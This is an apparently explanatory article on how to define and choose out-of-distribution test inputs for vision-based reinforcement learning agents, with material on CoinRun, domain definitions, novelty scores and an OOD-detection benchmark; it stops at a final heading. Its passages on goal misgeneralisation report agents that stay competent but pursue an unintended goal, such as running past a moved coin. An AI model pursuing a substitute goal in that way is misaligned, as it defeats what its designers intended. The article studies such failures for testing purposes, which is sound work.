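# Choosing meaningful out-of-distribution test inputs for vision-based reinforcement learning agents

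## What a pixel-based agent learns from, and why its test inputs are hard to choose

A pixel-based agent is a learned controller that maps an image, or a short stack of images, to an action. The image may be a frame of a video game or the view from a robot's camera. For games, the usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the game returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such agents on seven Atari games. Their network received the video, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and a list of legal actions, and it surpassed a human expert on three of the games.

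For years, researchers mostly tested such agents on the same game they had trained on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice at length. A high score on the training game is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when something changes. Testing that requires changed inputs, which are harder to choose than they seem.

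### One step of a game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple side-scrolling game built to study how agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An episode, or one attempt at a level, ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

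The game's latent state consists of the level layout, the positions of the character, obstacles and coin, and the character's speed. The renderer, the game's drawing code, turns this state into a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. The policy, the function the agent has learned, maps the image to a probability for each action, for example 0.9 for jumping to the right and small probabilities for the other actions. The game samples an action from these probabilities, applies its rules to the latent state, and produces a new latent state and a reward, which is nearly always zero. The renderer then draws the new state, and the loop repeats.

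The agent never receives the latent state, and a single image often leaves it ambiguous. For example, a still frame of a ball does not show which way the ball is flying. Mnih and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent the last four frames together. Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares into the corner of each CoinRun frame to encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Anyone who edits a frame by hand has to account for such details. If they move the character but leave the squares unchanged, the frame shows the character in its new position with the speed it had in the old one.

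### The vocabulary

The standard model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent gets an observation instead of the state. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on a platform game with adjustable graphics, defines a POMDP with eight parts, (S, A, P, r, Ω, O, ρ₀, γ).

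| Symbol | Meaning | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| S | latent states s | layout, positions, speeds |
| A | actions a | run, jump and so on |
| P(s′ given s, a) | transition rule | the game's physics and collisions |
| r(s, a) | reward | a constant for the coin, otherwise zero |
| Ω | possible observations o | all 64 × 64 colour images |
| O(o given s) | renderer | the drawing code |
| ρ₀ | distribution of starting states | a random level, character at the left |
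| γ | discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 0.999 |

The policy is then π(a given o). The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return. Discounting makes a late reward worth less than an early one. A good CoinRun agent takes 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, so with γ at 0.999 the coin is worth about 95 per cent of its undiscounted value on the shortest levels and about 61 per cent on the longest.

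Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. In CoinRun it tracks return closely, since the coin is the only source of reward. In other environments the two can differ. Cherepanov and colleagues found that under several changes of graphics, their agent kept moving forward but stopped finishing the level. They also point out that a policy which fails both before and after a change shows hardly any drop in return. A value estimate is the agent's internal prediction, made from the current input, of the return still to come. It can be wrong when the agent behaves well, or right when the agent behaves badly.

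Three training methods recur in the evidence. A deep Q-network (DQN), from Mnih and colleagues, learns to estimate the return that would follow each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjusts the action probabilities directly and removes the incentive to move them far in a single update. Imitation learning needs no reward because it fits the policy to recorded pairs of an expert's observations and actions. Most game agents use DQN or PPO, while many robot policies use imitation learning.

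### Why a held-out test set does not simply carry over

The standard way to test an image classifier is to set aside some labelled photographs, train it on the rest and count its errors on the ones set aside. Both sets are usually drawn independently from the same source, so the count is a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on new photographs from that source.

Held-out testing can work for agents if whole levels are held out. CoinRun builds every level from a number called a seed, so Cobbe and colleagues could train on some seeds and test on others. Their smaller network, trained on 100 levels, solved 99 per cent of those levels but only 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The gap between the two scores measures overfitting, and this was a clear advance on testing with the training levels.

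The tester chooses the levels, but the agent's actions then determine which images of them it sees. In a classifier's test set, each photograph stays the same whatever the classifier predicted for the one before it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) draw the same contrast in *OOD-RL-Bench*, noting that a policy helps to generate its own future inputs, while a classifier's test inputs come from outside.

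A pixel-based agent's training data depends on its own actions. Mnih and colleagues give the example that if the action that currently looks best is to move left, the left side of the screen will dominate the next batch of training data, and if the preference switches to the right, the data will switch too. Their DQN reduced this effect by learning from a store of the last million frames, collected under many earlier versions of the policy and with many random actions mixed in. The agent therefore learns from a stream of images shaped by a changing policy, and no fixed set of training images defines what it knows. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) consider withholding some of the collected frames from learning and testing on those, as one would with a classifier. They reject this method because it checks only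 how well the agent uses the data it has collected, so an agent that explored only a tiny part of the game could pass.

During testing, the same loop makes one error lead to others. Suppose the character jumps one step late and lands on a lower ledge. The frames that follow show a part of the level that a better jump would have skipped. If that part rarely appeared in training, the agent is more likely to make another error there. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call this covariate shift with compounding errors.

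*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect for imitation learning. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. In the worst case, it can make as many as T²ε errors on average over an episode of T steps, because one slip may lead to states the expert never visited, where nothing limits the error rate. With 300 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 90 errors, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would average 0.3 errors on 300 independent images. If the tester measures the error rate on states that the learner reaches, and the expert could recover from any slip within a few steps, the bound grows only in proportion to T. It therefore helps to know which states the agent reaches during testing and how easy it is to recover from a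 mistake there.

Evidence from driving and robotics, nearly all of it from imitation learning, suggests that this worry matters in practice. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared prediction error on recorded driving data with the quality of actual driving, and found that two models with identical error could drive very differently. Choosing better validation data and a better error measure made prediction error track driving quality much more closely. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) repeats the comparison for four imitation-trained policies on a cheap robot arm, with 930 real attempts at a pick-and-place task. Within each policy, lower error on held-out demonstrations was associated with more success, but no more closely than the number of training episodes was. Between policies the ranking was reversed,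 and the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Some attempts failed because the arm never moved, a fault that average error over a recording can easily hide. The study covers one task on one model of arm, so it cannot show how common such reversals are, but it is enough to show that measuring held-out error cannot replace running the agent.

A tester can therefore run two kinds of test. The first shows the agent a single image and records its action, which isolates the response to that image. The second lets the agent run from a changed starting point and measures what its response leads to, including the later inputs its actions produce.

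### Two kinds of new input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training process would rarely or never have produced. The held-out CoinRun levels above were new to the agent but not OOD in this sense, because the same generator made both the training and test levels. A description of an input as OOD should also specify how the input is unusual, and two respects matter most here.

An appearance shift changes how states are drawn but not how the game works. In the notation above, O changes while P and r stay the same. For example, a CoinRun level might keep its pits, enemies and final coin but have a floor and background drawn with artwork the agent had not seen in training, a change that a human player would barely notice. *Network Randomization* (2019) tested CoinRun agents on this kind of shift. Standard agents were nearly perfect on the themes they had trained on but succeeded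 in roughly 25 to 43 per cent of attempts on unseen ones.

Cherepanov and colleagues show exactly how such a change can reduce performance. If a policy reacts only to the current image, we can average its action probabilities over the images that the renderer might draw for each latent state. This gives a policy over latent states, π_O(a given s), that depends on the renderer. New artwork therefore has the same effect as keeping the game the same and changing the latent-state policy that plays it. Any loss of performance must come from the change in π_O, because nothing else has changed.

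A situation shift changes the latent state itself by adding, removing or moving an object. For example, a test level might keep the usual artwork but put the coin on a ledge halfway along, when in training it always lay against the wall at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built levels with the coin moved in this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agent generally ran past it to the end.

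The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to the kind of shift. New artwork alters nearly the whole frame but should not change the right action, while moving a coin alters only a small patch and may reverse it. Many test environments also mix state and observation shifts. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state, 29 vary the observation, and 34 vary more than one thing, counting rewards and dynamics as well. When an agent fails in a mixed test, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure.

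### Two ways to fail

On a new input, an agent may lose its competence and run into a saw, stand still or jump into a pit. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalisation failure. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. It may still clear pits and dodge enemies, for example, but head for the wrong place. Their formal definition requires that the test reward is low and that the agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward function better than it fits a policy not optimised for anything.

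Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze agents had largely consistent preferences when shown pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. We therefore can't safely assume that agents mostly fail in the first way, by becoming erratic.

An agent that dies on the first obstacle and an agent that crosses the whole level but misses the coin both score zero, so the reward cannot distinguish these two failures. To tell them apart, we need a record of where the agent went and a level in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes are in different places.

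### What the tester has to decide

Testers first have to decide which inputs matter. A CoinRun frame consists of 12,288 numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible frames has 29,593 digits, and almost all of those frames look like static. Witty and colleagues remark that poor behaviour on a random array of pixels is unsurprising, and it would be odd to count it against a CoinRun agent. Testers therefore have to draw a line somewhere between static and the frames of ordinary play.

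The tester then has to pick informative inputs, because many frames inside that line teach the tester nothing. For example, on flat ground with the coin ahead on the right, an agent that has learned to fetch coins runs right. An agent that has learned to reach the end of the level does the same, as does a constant policy, which ignores its input and always runs right.

The tester also has to define a good response, because the training reward does not always distinguish good responses from bad ones. If the tester seals the coin behind a wall, the agent might wait, search for a way round or carry on to the end of the level, and all three earn zero. The tester has to decide which of these is acceptable before running the test, because a tester who decides afterwards can find a reason to call almost anything a pass.

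## Defining which part of input space matters

The DQN of Mnih and colleagues takes four stacked greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Each of these 28,224 pixels has 256 possible values, so the network accepts 256²⁸²²⁴ different inputs, or about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰. As with CoinRun frames, nearly all of them look like static. In a picture of almost anything, most pixels are about as bright as the pixel beside them, but if we fill the stack at random, the chance that even half the pixels come within 10 grey levels of their left-hand neighbour is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰⁰.

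A game has far fewer possible situations than the 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ possible inputs. In Amidar, the Atari game that Witty and colleagues rebuilt for their experiments, a player walks along the lines of a grid and fills in 88 segments while five enemies patrol. There are 2⁸⁸ patterns of filled and unfilled segments, about 3 × 10²⁶. If the player and every enemy could each stand in a thousand places, there would be about 3 × 10⁴⁴ situations. The tester must choose how many inputs beyond these situations to treat as relevant, and that choice determines which failures count.

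### Five nested sets

One way to start is to shrink the set of all inputs in stages, with a stricter condition for membership each time.

| Set | Condition for membership | CoinRun example that the next set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All pixel arrays | the network accepts it | static |
| Renderable images | the drawing code could produce it | the character halfway inside a solid block |
| Valid states | it obeys the game's rules | the coin on a ledge halfway along the level |
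| Reachable states | some policy gets there from a training start | the character idling on a side ledge that leads nowhere |
| On-policy states | the trained agent gets there by itself | none, since this is the smallest set |

The three inner sets contain latent states, which become images only when a renderer draws them. An appearance shift can therefore produce an unfamiliar image of a familiar state, such as ordinary CoinRun play with unseen artwork. A full description of a test input includes both the state and how it is drawn. For agents that take several frames at once, the frames must also all come from one stretch of play. Four ordinary frames that each show the coin in a different place do not form a renderable input.

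Witty and colleagues define the inner sets by probability. A state is on-policy if an agent following its policy π from a training start meets it with probability greater than some small α. It is reachable if any policy would meet it with probability greater than α. Off-policy states are the reachable ones that are not on-policy, and unreachable states are the valid ones that no policy reaches.

They attach a kind of performance to each set. Write v_π(s) for the return that the agent would actually get on average from state s, v\*(s) for the most that any policy could get, and v̂(s) for the agent's own estimate. The versions with q, such as q_π(s, a), give the return after first taking action a. With δ and β as small tolerances, an agent has high performance at

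- repetition, if |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β for every on-policy state s;
- interpolation, if |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β for every off-policy state s and every action a;
- extrapolation, if the same two inequalities as for interpolation hold for every unreachable state s and every action a.

The inequality with δ holds when the agent predicts its own return accurately, and the one with β holds when it plays nearly as well as possible. Both must hold for every state in the set, so testing a sample of states can disprove the property but cannot prove it. An agent can also pass on repetition states and fail on extrapolation states, as Witty and colleagues found in Amidar.

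In most games q\* is unknown, so Witty and colleagues compare agents by the reward they collect from the same state, where the optimum is the same for both. This comparison cannot distinguish agents in a state from which no reward is available. Their value estimates can still be informative there, since a good agent should predict a return near zero.

In their gridworld example, the agent starts in a fixed cell and moves one column to the right on every step, either staying in its row or shifting up or down by one. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal. After k steps it must be in column k, no more than k rows above or below its starting row, so the reachable cells form a widening wedge. For example, if the agent starts in the middle of the left edge of a grid nine rows high, the first five columns, before any obstacle, contain 45 cells, and the wedge covers 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25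 of them. A trained agent that always takes the same route passes through 5, which leaves 20 off-policy cells inside the wedge and 20 unreachable cells in the two left-hand corners. In the original grid, a wall further along creates a third unreachable patch behind it. The agent can still get to the goal from the upper left corner, so starting it there is a fair test.

Suppose the agent keeps a separate value for each cell and action in a table. With enough exploration, it visits all 25 cells in the wedge and its entries for them become exact, so it passes on repetition and interpolation at any tolerance. Its entries for the corners keep their initial values. Most people would say that this agent has not generalised at all, and of the three definitions, only extrapolation gives that result. Unreachable states are also more practical for an outside evaluator without the training records, who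 can be sure that the agent never visited them but cannot tell which off-policy states it visited in training.

Whether a state is unreachable depends on which starting states count as part of training. If only the levels in the training set count, every held-out CoinRun level is unreachable. Counting every level the generator can make would make the held-out levels reachable, but states with the coin halfway along the level would still be unreachable. Anyone who reports a test on unreachable states should specify the set of starting states.

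"Extrapolation" also has a different, geometric meaning. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) asked whether test images lie inside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They found that all the test images in standard collections such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) lie outside it. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with the nearest points of the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent, and people could hardly recognise the resulting images either. The hull is therefore useless as a boundary for testing, because ordinary photographs fall outside it and much of what lies inside is blur.

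### Four ways to draw the boundary

Witty and colleagues count a state as valid if the transition function P is defined for it. An array of random pixels corresponds to no position of the player or the enemies, so it has no next state, no return to estimate and no best action, which is why they remark that poor play there is unsurprising. The set of valid states also depends on the claim being tested. Showing that an agent generalises within Amidar requires rules for the player and the enemies, while showing that it generalises across all Atari games also requires rules for such things as the paddle in Breakout. Changing the transition function itself changes the returns and the best actions, and Witty and colleagues class that as transfer learning, a separate problem.

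A game's rules are exact and the same for every agent, but they cover only states, not how those states look. CoinRun's physics has no term for brightness, so it can't be used to decide whether a washed-out frame belongs in a test. A robot's surroundings don't have a written transition function.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) as guidance for companies that want to use machine learning in safety-related aviation systems. Under this guidance, the applicant sets the boundaries of intended use by describing two domains. The operational domain gives the conditions, such as weather and geography, in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines this for the learned component. It can add parameters that matter only to that component, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or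 the blur that vibration causes. The applicant gives each parameter a range and, if the parameter has a counterpart in the operational domain, traces it back to that counterpart.

The ranges may depend on one another. If a camera lengthens its exposure in dim light, for example, heavy blur occurs mostly in low light and rarely in bright sun. Independent ranges for blur and brightness would still include heavy blur in bright sun. EASA accepts a definition in words for parameters that have no natural numeric scale, such as the weather in a picture. It also wants applicants to identify infeasible corner cases, which are extreme combinations that cannot happen.

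The guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so testers of game agents can use its format but can't claim that the guidance endorses their tests. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its approach for aircraft with the practice for self-driving cars, where developers build the domain from scenarios. Ranges are easier to sample from, but scenarios better capture the order of events, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

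Testers who write down a domain should watch for the temptation to narrow it until the agent passes. EASA lets the applicant narrow the ranges to the area where the model performs as required, and suggests that the applicant could stop refining once it does. That is reasonable for a product, because the operator can switch the component off in conditions outside those ranges, such as heavy rain. But a test that leaves out every condition in which the agent fails will always give a perfect score.

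Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, instead divide the input space by whether the model's output is correct. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, and all other inputs are out-of-model-scope. The definition is intended for runtime monitors, which check a network's outputs during use and discard unsafe ones. They argue that such a monitor should detect errors, and that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error.

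Their experiments on image classifiers support this. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. No step clearly marks the point where the images become out-of-distribution (OOD), and the network still classified more than a third of the brightest images correctly. They also simulated a perfect detector of OOD images by using the known labels. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in at least half the experiments, because the network also misclassified some in-distribution images.

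Model scope is clearly defined, but a tester cannot draw test inputs from it, because the model is right on every input in it. Model scope is what the test measures. It also differs between models, so two agents would be tested on different inputs.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, define "out-of-model-scope" differently. Their network locates the corners of a runway in images of the approach. An input is out of scope if the network's internal activity lacks the runway features on which its answers normally depend. A correct answer reached by luck is therefore out of scope under this definition, but in scope under that of Guérin and colleagues. An image can also be well within the ODD and still be out of scope. To test a detector, they cropped images so that all four corners fell outside the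 frame, and mixed these with normal crops. The detector used about 34 of 512 internal features. Given one crop of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 96 per cent of the time. However, a missing runway is the easy case, and the experiment does not show whether the detector would catch a clearly visible runway that the network misreads.

The last candidate is human ability, where an input counts if a person could still do the task from it. This gives testers a way to exclude images that nobody can read. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, and if people can't see the dog, that is a decent reason to drop it. Testers who generate images automatically can use the same standard to remove invalid ones. Human judgement is a much less reliable guide to what an agent will find difficult. Guérin and colleagues criticise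 a benchmark built from images that two annotators had both marked as out-of-distribution, because a network does not necessarily struggle with the images that people find hard. Conversely, few people would notice a change to the two corner squares that encode the character's speed in CoinRun, but an agent may rely on those squares.

These boundaries can give different results for the same frame. For example, a frame from ordinary CoinRun play might show the character at the edge of a pit, but be brightened until the floor is almost white. Under the rules of the environment, the frame is included because its latent state is common in ordinary play. A written domain that limits brightness to 1.5 times the normal level excludes it. A person who can barely make out the edge of the pit would include it. Under model scope, the frame is in scope for an agent that jumps and out of scope for one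 that runs into the pit. It is also in scope for a constant policy that always jumps to the right, which would do the same if shown static.

A written domain is the best basis for a test because it covers both the states and how they are drawn, and a second person can check it before any results come in. The rules of the environment still supply the state variables, and human readers remove unreadable images. The tester runs the test to find the agent's scope. A novelty score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data, can rank inputs within the domain but gives no reason for choosing a particular cutoff.

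### Should every input count?

All this assumes that a tester may leave out most inputs, and some people who work on AI safety would object. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from the worry that a system may perform well on average in training but still behave terribly on some input in use. The essay adopts an idea from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a system should behave "acceptably" on every input. This is a fairly reasonable demand because acceptable behaviour requires much less than good performance. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. If a robot arm's camera shows static, standing still would be acceptable and swinging at full speed would not. By this standard, static is a meaningful test input, although it tests whether the agent behaves acceptably rather than how skilled it is.

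Broken sensors and attackers strengthen the case for testing inputs that the task would not normally produce. A camera with a loose cable sends frames that no renderer would draw, and an attacker looks for the inputs that the tester left out as too rare. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes superhuman systems such as AlphaZero, a program for board games, as highly vulnerable to attack, and raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will continue to lag behind average ability. AlphaZero does not play from pixels, but there is no obvious reason to expect agents that do to be safer.

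The usual reply is that most of these inputs never occur. Testing them all is also impossible, since a machine that had checked a billion arrays a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁶ of the 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰, and a random sample would just be static. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so testers have to assume something about the type and degree of change. Researchers make such assumptions even in settings they call "open-world". For example, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a detector for everything that is not a hot dog, which is assumed to receive only realistic images and no sketches. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* itself acknowledges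 that inputs matter more if they are more likely to occur in use.

However, testing the likely inputs gives weaker assurance than it may seem. In the essay's simple model, a system has behaved acceptably on n independent inputs, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m inputs from the same source is then m/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 passes, that is 9 per cent for the next 1,000 inputs and 50 per cent for the next 10,000. The calculation no longer applies if the later inputs come from a different source.

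The disagreement largely goes away if the tester defines two zones. The agent must do the task in the inner zone. It only has to behave acceptably in the outer zone, which contains inputs that could arrive through a known fault or vulnerability. The size of the outer zone depends on the equipment. Someone who can hang a poster in front of a robot controls a patch of the scene, while someone who can write to the video feed controls every pixel. The outer zone may be almost empty for a game agent that gets its frames straight from the rendering code, but it should not be for a robot arm that works next to people.

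### Writing the domain on one page

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) reports that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domains that EASA requires, and proposes a tabular language for defining them. A table also suits pixel-based agents.

1. Write the claim that the test should support in one sentence, for example "the agent collects the coin in any level with the standard physics". The claim determines which state variables belong on the page.
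2. List the state variables, with the range of each in training and in the test. Note where one range depends on another.
3. Do the same for the rendering factors. Where no number fits, use words and attach a sample image from each end of the range.
4. List the sensor faults and attacks that could reach the agent, and how long each could last. They make up the outer zone.
5. List the exclusions, each with a reason that someone else could check.
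6. Give the page to a person who knows the environment and has seen no results. EASA has subject-matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. Then date the page, and record every later change.

For a CoinRun agent, part of the page might look like this, with invented ranges.

| Entry | In training | In the test | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin position | at the far right | any ledge within reach | physics unchanged |
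| Character's start | far left | any ground clear of obstacles | corner squares must show the true speed |
| Artwork | training themes | training themes and five new ones | pit edges must stay visible |
| Brightness | 1 | 0.7 to 1.5 | at least 0.9 with dark artwork |
| Repeated frame | never | up to 10 steps | fault on a slow computer; acceptable behaviour only |
| Character inside a block | never | excluded | collision rules forbid it |
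| Static | never | excluded | game and agent share one computer, with no camera |

Deciding which inputs to exclude takes the most care, because nobody will look for failures among them. An input can be excluded as too unlikely only if there is an estimate of how often it occurs and nobody hostile can choose it. Poor performance on an input is a test result, so it is never a reason to exclude that input. A reason for exclusion can also stop applying. Static is excluded here only because the game and the agent run on one computer. If the frames are later sent over a network, static becomes a possible fault and belongs in the outer zone, and the tester has to run new tests for it.

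## Measuring how new an input is, and what networks do far from training

Once the domain is defined, a novelty score can rank its inputs from familiar to strange. To test a score, researchers compute it for a mix of familiar and new inputs and report its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

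### Six scores and what they miss

The most direct score comes from a classifier that separates training images from test images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, first use a network that already recognises everyday objects to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. They then fit a linear classifier to the features of equal numbers of training and test images. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to test images being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them completely.

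Kang and colleagues point out that a test set consisting of one particular kind of training image will get a high score, even though the network probably handles it well. If one CoinRun training frame in ten shows an enemy and a tester picks only frames that do, the classifier can use the enemies to separate the sets, but the agent has seen thousands of such frames. The method also needs a batch of test images in advance, so it suits a tester but not a monitor that has to score one frame at a time.

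Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. The score is the squared difference ‖x − g(f(x))‖². An autoencoder trained only on the training images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, but Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful one can rebuild some of them well. The error also weights all pixels equally, whatever they depict. A coin that covers 25 of a frame's 4,096 pixels barely affects the total wherever it lies, while a new background changes most of the pixels that contribute to it.

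A related method fits a probability model to the training images and treats improbable images as new. Such models often assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to the training images. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, explain this with a normal distribution in many dimensions. With 12,288 independent dimensions of variance 1, one for each number in a CoinRun frame, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly every sample lies about √12,288 ≈ 111 units away. The most probable point is therefore unlike any sample. Their score divides the squared slope of the log-density by its curvature. For this distribution, the ratio is close to 1 on ordinary samples and 0 at the mean.

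Feature-space distance uses the agent's own network to measure how new an image is. The tester takes the features φ(x) from a late layer, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ over the training images, and scores a new image by the squared Mahalanobis distance, (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ). This measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. The score misses anything the network did not learn to represent. If the coin was always at the far right in training, an agent can do well without representing it, and a frame with the coin halfway along may then have ordinary features.

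Ensemble disagreement requires training several copies of the network from different random starting weights. The score is the variance of their outputs, which should be low where the copies had training data and high elsewhere. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested this on DQN agents playing Pong with corrupted frames, keeping only the corruptions that made the agent fail. Disagreement between value estimates reached an AUC of 0.91 under moderate motion blur. Unexpectedly, the AUC fell to 0.84 under stronger blur, and from 0.82 to 0.63 as pixelation became coarser. It rose from 0.65 to 0.83 as random pixel noise increased. These are the best results from repeated trials, so typical results are lower.

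The entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a given o) log π(a given o), is zero when the agent puts all its probability on one action and highest when every action is equally likely. Training lowers the entropy on the frames the agent trains on, so high entropy might indicate an unfamiliar frame. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on four levels each, kept the eight agents that reached the maximum return, and compared frames from the training levels with frames from newly generated levels. The trained policy's entropy had a median AUC of 0.63, slightly below an autoencoder's 0.65. The policy's entropy after only the first training update had a higher median AUC, 0.74. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network starts with general features and later narrows them to those that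 help earn reward.

An agent can also be confident and wrong. A policy that always jumps right has zero entropy on every frame, and entropy gives no warning when an agent runs confidently past a moved coin. Action probabilities still contain some information. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used five measures based on them, including entropy, to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask for help on levels with the coin moved. All five did better than never asking, but that is a weak baseline, since asking at random moments would probably help too.

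Next-state prediction error takes account of what happens after the agent acts. The tester trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the gap between the prediction and the outcome. Mittag and colleagues use an ensemble to draw several predictions, and their score is the squared distance from the outcome to the nearest one. This can catch a fault in which every observation looks normal but the world responds wrongly to the controls. It helps little when a coin has been moved, because the physics stays the same, and it can't score a single frame. For a pixel-based agent, the model also has to predict images or their features, which is much harder than predicting a handful of measurements.

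### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 to compare such scores on the same faults. Four of its eight detectors are scores from the list above: Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error, ensemble disagreement and next-state prediction error. The other four are statistical. The first summarises a rolling window of recent readings by features such as means and slopes, the second estimates how densely the training data cover a point, the third keeps a running total of deviations, and the fourth measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. The benchmark does not include policy entropy.

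The agent is a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps and then scored 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies that began at step 166.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Best detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | random error in every reading | window features | 0.999 |
| Broken correlation | some readings appear in shuffled order | window features | 0.999 |
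| Sensor dropout | readings fall to zero at random | window features | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | all readings shift and spread out | density estimate | 0.997 |
| Scaled dynamics | every movement becomes larger | next-state prediction | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | an engine command keeps repeating | density estimate | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | movements grow over 200 steps | next-state prediction | 0.869 |
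| Observation delay | readings arrive late | next-state prediction | 0.697 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | movements grow only when the main engine fires | next-state prediction | 0.636 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, but delayed ones were hard because each is normal on its own. The only sign of a problem is that a delayed reading doesn't match the current action and its consequences. Late video frames should be hard to detect for the same reason.

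Next-state prediction had the best average AUC, 0.874, but worked poorly as an alarm. Its threshold was the largest error on normal data held back for calibration. With that threshold, the alarm took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to go off, compared with 49 for the window features. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous steps would also flag 38 per cent of normal steps.

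If something changes midway through an episode, comparing a detector's scores from before and after the change can also overstate how well it detects that change. When Mittag and colleagues made this comparison for a fault, the detector based on neighbouring trajectories had an AUC of 0.901. But its scores also rise towards the end of normal episodes. When they compared faulty and normal episodes at the same time steps, its AUC fell to 0.539.

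The main limitation here is that the lander's observation is a vector of eight numbers, such as its height, speed and tilt, rather than an image. The results also come from only one policy in one environment. The density estimate, which performed best in two rows, is known to get worse as the number of dimensions grows, so I would not expect this ranking of detectors to hold for camera frames.

### Unfamiliar to the network, or from a different source?

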